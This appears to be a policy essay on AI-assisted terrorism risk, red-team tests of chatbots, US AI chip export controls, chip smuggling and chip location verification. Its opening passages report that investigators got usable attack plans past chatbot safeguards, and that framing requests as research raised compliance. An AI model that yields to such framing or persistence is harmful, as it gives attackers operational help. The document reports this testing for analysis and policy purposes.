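Three groups are too few to show how much AI might help an ordinary attacker. Several organisations have tried to test this directly, and their results differ somewhat.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO investigators posed as attackers, giving two platforms a scenario involving a mass-casualty bombing and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

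GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date when the targeted event was not taking place, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

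Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not made one. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own, and MeriTalk confirms that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience. These are serious objections to treating the tests as a measure of added danger, but they don't affect the finding that a determined user could get past the safeguards of four leading companies within a day.

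OpenAI has since repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses with its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, although nobody outside the company has verified this. The check also reused requests that had worked on an older model, but an attacker facing the new one would try different wording.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, tested many more models much less persistently. According to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*, the organisation gave 27 models requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist use and graded 2,339 answers. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. The testers judged that about a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a normal web search would easily find. When they presented the same technical question as research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per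 cent.

Each test was a single question in English, and the testers did not try again after a refusal. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, therefore calls the results a lower bound. This seems right for a persistent attacker, though the share of helpful answers also depends on which models the testers chose. Two were open models with their safety training removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

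An attacker can try several models and needs only one of them to help. If each of five models had a one-in-three chance of giving meaningful help, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. The chances are not actually independent, because companies train their models to refuse many of the same things. But the most permissive model still matters more than the average, which is one reason Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, wants the United States and China to adopt common safeguards.

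### From information to a working weapon

Neither test measured whether someone with the information could carry out the work. Aum's biologists had the scientific literature and years to read it, and they still failed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI would help novices carry out laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks chosen to resemble some of the work needed to reconstruct a virus.

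AI evidently did not make novices competent at virology. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

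The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were far behind those of late 2026. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current ones, so it restricts its newest models more tightly. The company's inability to rule out such help is much weaker than evidence that the models would help a terrorist.

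A group like Aum would also have been quite different from the people in the trial, because it had scientists, money and several years. Endo already knew basic biology and needed someone to look at his failed work and tell him what was wrong with it. A patient expert adviser might have helped him more than it would help a novice. To learn whether AI can be that adviser, researchers would have to test trained scientists working outside their speciality, which would be more expensive and more dangerous than testing novices.

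Companies' evidence on biological misuse does not yet point to extremist groups. Anthropic's report includes five cases of worrying biological research, and the people involved were all working scientists, some with state support. The company does not claim that any of them meant harm, but it warns that users who openly state a violent purpose are usually less sophisticated, so a competent group might look much like a legitimate laboratory. Five cases that one company chose to publish are also a poor guide to how often such cases occur.

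### Supporters, suppliers and software

The two armed movements are easier to place on Trager and Zagorcheva's scale than the cult. The Houthis hold territory and have goals that other governments can bargain over, so they are the easiest of the three to deter, provided the threat concerns a specific act. Boko Haram is harder to deter, and its factions differ, but both movements have supporters and some interests that a state could threaten or satisfy. Aum's leaders had little in common with the Japanese state. The cult's followers and suppliers were probably the best targets for a threat, at least while it still hoped to escape notice.

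"Terrorist groups" is therefore too broad a category for deciding who can have which capability. A ban on helping the Houthis build missiles may be sensible, but the claim that they ignore consequences is a poor justification for it. Aum is a much better example of the danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and very few groups have resembled it.

AI may nevertheless make deterrence harder in all three cases by reducing the number of people an attack requires. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, argues that future AI could make bomb plots more dangerous by making plotters more skilled and by making them harder to detect, partly because they would no longer need to contact other people for help. Trager and Zagorcheva expect such helpers to be easier to deter.

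Suppose each person who helps with an attack has a 5 per cent chance of backing out or going to the police. With 20 helpers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If AI replaces 15 of them, that chance falls to about 23 per cent. The Yemen cell had already used AI in place of software engineers. If it had needed to recruit engineers, one might have refused, talked to a relative or sold what he knew to a foreign intelligence service.

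A model that runs on a company's own computers can make up for some of that loss, because the company, like other helpers, can refuse to help the group or inform on it. Anthropic did both with the Yemen cell, but too late to stop it from building tools it could use offline. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't depend on such a company.

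## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

A group needs chips to run a downloaded model on its own machines, and a government needs many more to train a frontier model. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep these chips from rogue actors. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, but mainly to hold back China, a great power that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to deter.

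### Why governments try to control chips

Anyone can send model weights or an algorithm abroad as a file, but chips have to travel as cargo. A server containing eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. Someone has to buy it, ship it, and supply it with power and cooling, and each step can leave a record.

Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States claims authority over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

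Training frontier AI models requires huge numbers of chips. The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, and no buyer could pass off an order of that size as being for personal use.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. It said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

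The rules scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS now calls this measure Total Processing Performance (TPP). An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same.

Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit, at 4,992, and reached the second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a similarly altered H100, the H800. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s, so R1's success is weak evidence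 of what a Chinese company could have done under a tighter rule.

In October 2023, BIS stopped using the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips as a test for control, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rules. It also extended the rules to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), described the changes as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its kind would have been controlled.

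Two later rules covered other parts of the supply chain. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), issued that December, restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check more carefully whose designs they were manufacturing. A few months before the 2025 rule, analysts had found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply.

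### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have extended licensing to the whole world and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would almost always be refused. Most other countries fell into a middle group, limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027 unless the buyer obtained special approval.

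Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule was meant to make it less likely that malicious actors would get access to advanced AI models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that "countries of concern" were already using AI for offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. Of all the American chip rules, the diffusion rule came closest to the worldwide system that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed two months later. It also covered the weights of some models.

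Even so, it would have done little to stop a small group. A company in the middle group of countries could buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s, enough for 212 eight-chip servers.

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying. According to Kharon, which advises companies on sanctions and trade controls, BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia had also opposed the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains that BIS instead issued guidance to help exporters recognise suspicious buyers. BIS took another 18 months to formally repeal the rule, and until then lawyers were unsure which parts still applied.

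### Permission to sell to China

The administration changed its policy on direct sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration agreed to license the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

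President Trump then approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Silberling (2026), in *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal*, quotes two Democratic members of Congress who date the approval to December 2025. The Associated Press, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, dates it to January 2026, when BIS made the policy a formal rule. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022.

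In November 2026, senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks said that Nvidia had reportedly received approval to export "hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips to China, some of them to companies with military ties, according to the Associated Press's *Fury in Congress Over Huang's Reinstatement as Lawmakers Move Forward With Hearings* (2026). The senators were relying on reports, and the approved chips may not have been delivered. Even so, US policy had moved far from denying China any chip that mattered for military advantage.

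### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because their data centres were renting computing power to China (National Law Review, 2026). The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting counted.

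BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

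Under this rule, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable. BIS expects suppliers to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes the supplier knew about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the rule covers indirect access, for example when a company elsewhere rents chips to train a model for a Chinese customer.

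The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as linked if they share resources and balance work across a network, even without a dedicated physical connection. This should stop an operator from splitting one large training run between several buildings. A company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, which would not help much with a single large training run but could help with smaller experiments or serving a finished model to users.

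Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt, provided they do not generate text, images, audio, video or software.

The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Diversion means moving a controlled item from its declared buyer or destination to one that is not permitted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. When deciding on other applications, BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls (second article in the National Law Review, 2026). Commerce has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China's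 remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The exemption shows whom Washington considers a responsible actor. An American-owned data centre in Johor can get its chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one nearby has to apply for one. The American owner is more accountable to the United States because American courts and investigators can easily reach it, though it is not necessarily more careful or better-intentioned.

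The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this restriction will immediately disrupt unapproved designers in Israel.

BIS claims that rentals to a Chinese company have been illegal since 2023 if that company was the data centre's main user. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and the first National Law Review article ridicules the idea that companies were breaking a rule nobody had told them about. If BIS enforces this reading, it could punish companies that relied on its earlier silence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) therefore treats existing arrangements as a priority for review.

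BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen with a BIS rule.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

It takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips, for example 334 of Nvidia's B200s.

This is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model abroad. A training run that needed 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, would take about 36 years on 757 chips. A state programme that needed rented chips on this scale would have to get a licence, deceive the data centre, or find chips elsewhere.

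A Chinese company could still complete a smaller project without exceeding the threshold, such as training a model that was near the frontier at the end of 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, excluding earlier experiments, on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 757 such chips, the same run would take about five months. Better training methods will let developers train more capable models on the same number of chips.

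The threshold is too high to constrain a small group. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, about 1 per cent of the limit. A server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold R1, whose 671 billion parameters take up roughly 671 gigabytes at one byte each. It would draw about as much power as four electric kettles, so nobody would find it by looking for unusual electricity use.

The headquarters test would miss most such groups. Nigeria is not under an American arms embargo, so a front company that Boko Haram registered there could rent 1,000 chips in Europe without triggering the new control on data centres. North Korea is under an embargo, but its operatives already get jobs under false identities and could presumably rent a server the same way.

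Even if BIS lowered the threshold a hundredfold, the rule would not cover terrorist groups, because it applies to companies with headquarters in China. To stop a terrorist group from renting a server, cloud companies everywhere would have to check the identity and purpose of customers who rent very little computing power, most of whom would be students, small businesses and researchers. A government might reasonably decide that this was worth the trouble, but it would be a different policy from the one the United States has adopted.

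The rule as written also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. This gap matters more for China, though American authorities can at least inspect such a data centre more easily than one in Malaysia.

### How many chips smugglers move

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked from press reports and other public evidence of smuggling, and extrapolated to unreported cases.

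The range is very wide because successful smugglers avoid notice. Some chips may appear in several reports under different descriptions, and Chinese sellers may claim stock they do not have, but reporters will also have missed many shipments. The estimate is reasonable evidence that smuggling was more than negligible, but it cannot show whether the controls stopped most chips or only a few.

Court cases provide firmer evidence about particular shipments. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people in Florida over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through other countries. The following month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its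 owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The largest case began in March 2026. Prosecutors accused Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others of using a front company in Southeast Asia to send servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*, Liaw's trial will start in March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it was a victim, and have not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing in the case.

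Of these four cases, only the Texas case had produced a guilty plea when prosecutors announced it. If the Supermicro allegations are true, the $2.5 billion in that scheme alone would pay for 50,000 chips, assuming a price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server. That is five times the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range, although the servers may not all have reached China in 2024.

The figures below use the 2026 threshold to give a sense of scale. They treat smuggled chips as H100s, which overstates the total if many were older, and take "hundreds of thousands" to mean at least 200,000.

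| Quantity of chips | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip H100 server | 127,000 | 1% |
| 400 A100s in the Florida case | 2.0 million | 17% |
| Yearly allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 2.2 times |
| 10,000 smuggled chips (low estimate) | 158 million | 13 times |
| 140,000 smuggled chips (median estimate) | 2.2 billion | 185 times |
| 200,000 H200s licensed for China | 3.2 billion | 264 times |

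Better enforcement would help much more against a state than against a small group. If customs officers had stopped 99 per cent of 140,000 smuggled chips, 1,400 would have got through. That would be a small supply for a national AI programme, but a small group could fill 175 eight-chip servers with it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Its assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Associated Press. Silberling reports that Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years.

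American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of those chips to China. They opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired lawyers to conduct what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

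In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

No public finding supports the most serious claims. The US attorney general said on the day of the resignation that his department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, and China called the allegation unsubstantiated. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that Singaporean investigators found too little evidence that she had committed a crime, although they suspected her of giving inaccurate information to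 play down her role at the company. IBTimes UK's *'The Exact Tick-Tock'* (2026) reports that they did not investigate her for espionage.

On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so they need a licence for any item under US export controls and will probably not get one. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba and had lent money to Megaspeed. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

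Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Warren accused him of lying about smuggling and cited reports that Megaspeed's chips were turning up illegally in data centres and at a project in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). These remain allegations by a senator who had called for tighter controls.

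The government's delay is better documented than the suspected diversion. More than two years after the investigation opened, the government had neither charged Megaspeed nor cleared it. The Commerce Department had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, and on 13 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that Megaspeed was still not on it. If a company this large, with a well-known supplier, could remain under suspicion for so long, investigators would probably find it much harder to notice the diversion of a few servers.

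### Do the controls work?

Supporters say the controls slow a rival that could use AI for military purposes. Warren told the hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. The smuggling suggests that the controls matter, because Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy or make at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

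Chinese factories seemed unable to fill the gap quickly. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the policy worked, but if his figure was about right, smuggled chips may have been a substantial part of China's supply.

Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to about 50 per cent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors a reason to develop faster. Every sale Nvidia loses could become revenue for Huawei. But Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, and Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips years before October 2022. The controls probably increased Chinese demand for Chinese chips while limiting the machines and memory available to make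 them, so they could help China's chip industry in the long run even if they hurt it at first.

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and the policy changed so often that any one version is hard to judge. Nvidia twice altered its chips to fit the rules. The administration restricted the H20 and then approved the H200, which has almost seven times its TPP. By late 2026, a Malaysian data centre needed a licence to rent 758 H200s to Chinese companies, while Nvidia had reportedly received licences to sell them hundreds of thousands of advanced chips directly. Licensing direct sales has some logic, because the government can attach conditions to a sale it licenses but not to one it doesn't know about. But the chips are as useful to Chinese companies in Malaysia as in China, and they are harder to take back once they are in China.

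Even a consistent policy against China would fit awkwardly with MAIM, because it would limit the capabilities of one of the two great powers that deterrence is supposed to restrain. If the controls leave China far enough behind to fear American dominance, they give it more reason to sabotage American projects. Supporters of the controls could reply that a weaker Chinese AI industry would give China fewer means to threaten the United States, which is a sensible aim in an ordinary military rivalry.

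The controls could still help against the small pariah states that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. North Korea and Iran are under the same restrictions as China, and neither can make advanced chips in quantity or expect an American president to approve the sale of 200,000 H200s. A large North Korean data centre would be difficult to supply secretly. But a few smuggled servers would be enough to run a copied model, and export paperwork does not show where a server goes after it leaves its declared buyer. Unless the chip could report its location, BIS would have to inspect the buyer's data centre to discover that the server was missing.

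## Chips that report where they are

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a timed message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Hendrycks and colleagues list location reporting among the security features they want on AI chips.

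### Timing the reply

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server in kilometres satisfies

d ≤ 300 × t / 2.

A round trip of 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 600 km.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2025 estimate of chip smuggling, uses the example of a chip in Malaysia. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 km of the server. That rules out mainland China, because its nearest part, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip could still be in Singapore or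 part of Indonesia rather than Malaysia, but this hardly matters if the aim is to keep chips out of China.

Real replies are slower than the formula allows because signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example with measured delays. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a server in Osaka, about 400 km away. At the speed of light in fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, the chip could be up to 933 km from the server, which is still close enough to rule out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km and rules out very little.

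IAPS notes that a more cautious checker could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, since no connection can be faster. In this example, that would raise the limit for the Tokyo chip to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the checker would need a server closer to Tokyo to rule it out.

A slow reply proves almost nothing about where a chip is. According to IAPS, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip that took that long to reply could be anywhere on Earth, so an honest owner with a bad connection could fail the check. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends sending about 20 messages in a row, using the fastest reply, and flagging a chip only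 if the results stay suspicious for hours or days.

### Why the key has to stay secret

A chip's owner can delay its reply, but this can only make the chip look farther away, because a delay adds to the signal's travel time and can never shorten it. If a smuggler in Shenzhen slowed the replies, the chip's possible locations might extend as far as Peru, but they would still include China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a vague result would be a reason to investigate.

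A distant chip could appear close only if a device near the server answered for it, and that device would need the chip's key to give a valid answer. The distance limit is therefore reliable only if the key stays secret. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip itself, in a very small part that is difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might still extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities instead. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests, but those tests can't establish how well it would work on a million chips.

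Estimating a chip's exact location by combining delays from several servers is harder than showing that it is not in China. Published methods have reportedly achieved median errors below 100 km, but IAPS thinks capable adversaries could falsify the results. A simple upper limit on the chip's distance from a server is more robust and is enough for most export enforcement.

Satellite navigation would be more precise but is a poor alternative, because GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

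### Chips that do not answer

A smuggled chip may never reply from China, because its new owner has no reason to connect it to the servers. The check would then show only that the chip was not responding, which is still useful if BIS knows who was supposed to have it. For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of chips and their owners. It also notes that the check cannot work during shipping or storage, when many diversions happen, because the chip has to be installed and online.

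They also suggest a simpler test. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a place such as an American embassy. If an owner of 10,000 chips had sold 1,000 of them to China, 30 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one eight-chip server were missing, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

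The timing check is better at detecting small losses because it can cover every chip, but faults can also stop chips from responding. In one American computing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of AI chips a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to faults, and eight stolen ones would not stand out. Owners could be required to hand over broken chips, much as Hendrycks and colleagues want them to prove they have destroyed obsolete ones.

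Someone then has to follow up on the alarms. Avellar and Grunewald rate site inspections as highly effective but expensive. Inspectors can be fooled too. Prosecutors in the Supermicro smuggling case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about which servers a facility held.

### Controls that limit what a chip can do

Several proposals would go further and make a chip less useful if its owner broke the rules.

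A chip with an expiring licence would need a new digital permission every so often and would stop working without one. If licences lasted 30 days, a stolen server would be useful for a month at most, and a 100-day training run would need at least three renewals. This would penalise owners whose chips stopped reporting. It would also stop a small group with a single stolen server without anyone having to find them, which no export rule can do. But the chip would need a reliable clock, and an honest owner's data centre could stop if the licensing system failed.

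IAPS suggests limiting networking for chips whose location is in doubt until the owner explains. This would slow the exchange of data between chips and so hinder a large training run, which spreads its work over thousands of them, but a limit on links between servers would not affect a model that fits on one server. Even for training, such limits are only a partial obstacle. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s, whose links Nvidia had deliberately slowed.

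A third proposal is for chips to shut down if someone tampers with them. This would protect the other controls, because an expiring licence does little if the owner can remove the part that enforces it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses adding a secure processor that would enforce whatever rules the parties agreed on. If regulators could trust that processor completely, they would no longer need to know where the chip was.

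Estimates of how soon this could work vary. Avellar and Grunewald think companies could introduce timing checks in about a year, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years and says the protections on chips like the H100 are probably too weak, so new chips might be necessary. The estimates presumably differ partly because they assume different opponents. A firmware update may be enough against a reseller who fears prison, but checks that enforce an agreement between great powers have to withstand tampering by a state's best laboratories.

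### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House days later. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 is less demanding. It allows a year and requires a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic inspections of the buyer's site. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and the commerce secretary can waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

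The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so owners could have time to prepare. She says she has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and Commerce could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Working systems are better evidence that tracking is feasible. Avellar and Grunewald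 report that a rudimentary version of the timing check has worked on H100s, and Nvidia now has its own location software.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman who needed to approve it had done so, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

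### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Fleet Intelligence, the product that followed, has been generally available since May 2026. Customers install a program that sends data about their chips from their servers to Nvidia's cloud service. The program is open source, so customers can inspect it. It cannot disable chips or change how they run.

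Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could do little against smuggling while it was voluntary, because smugglers would not install it. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States.

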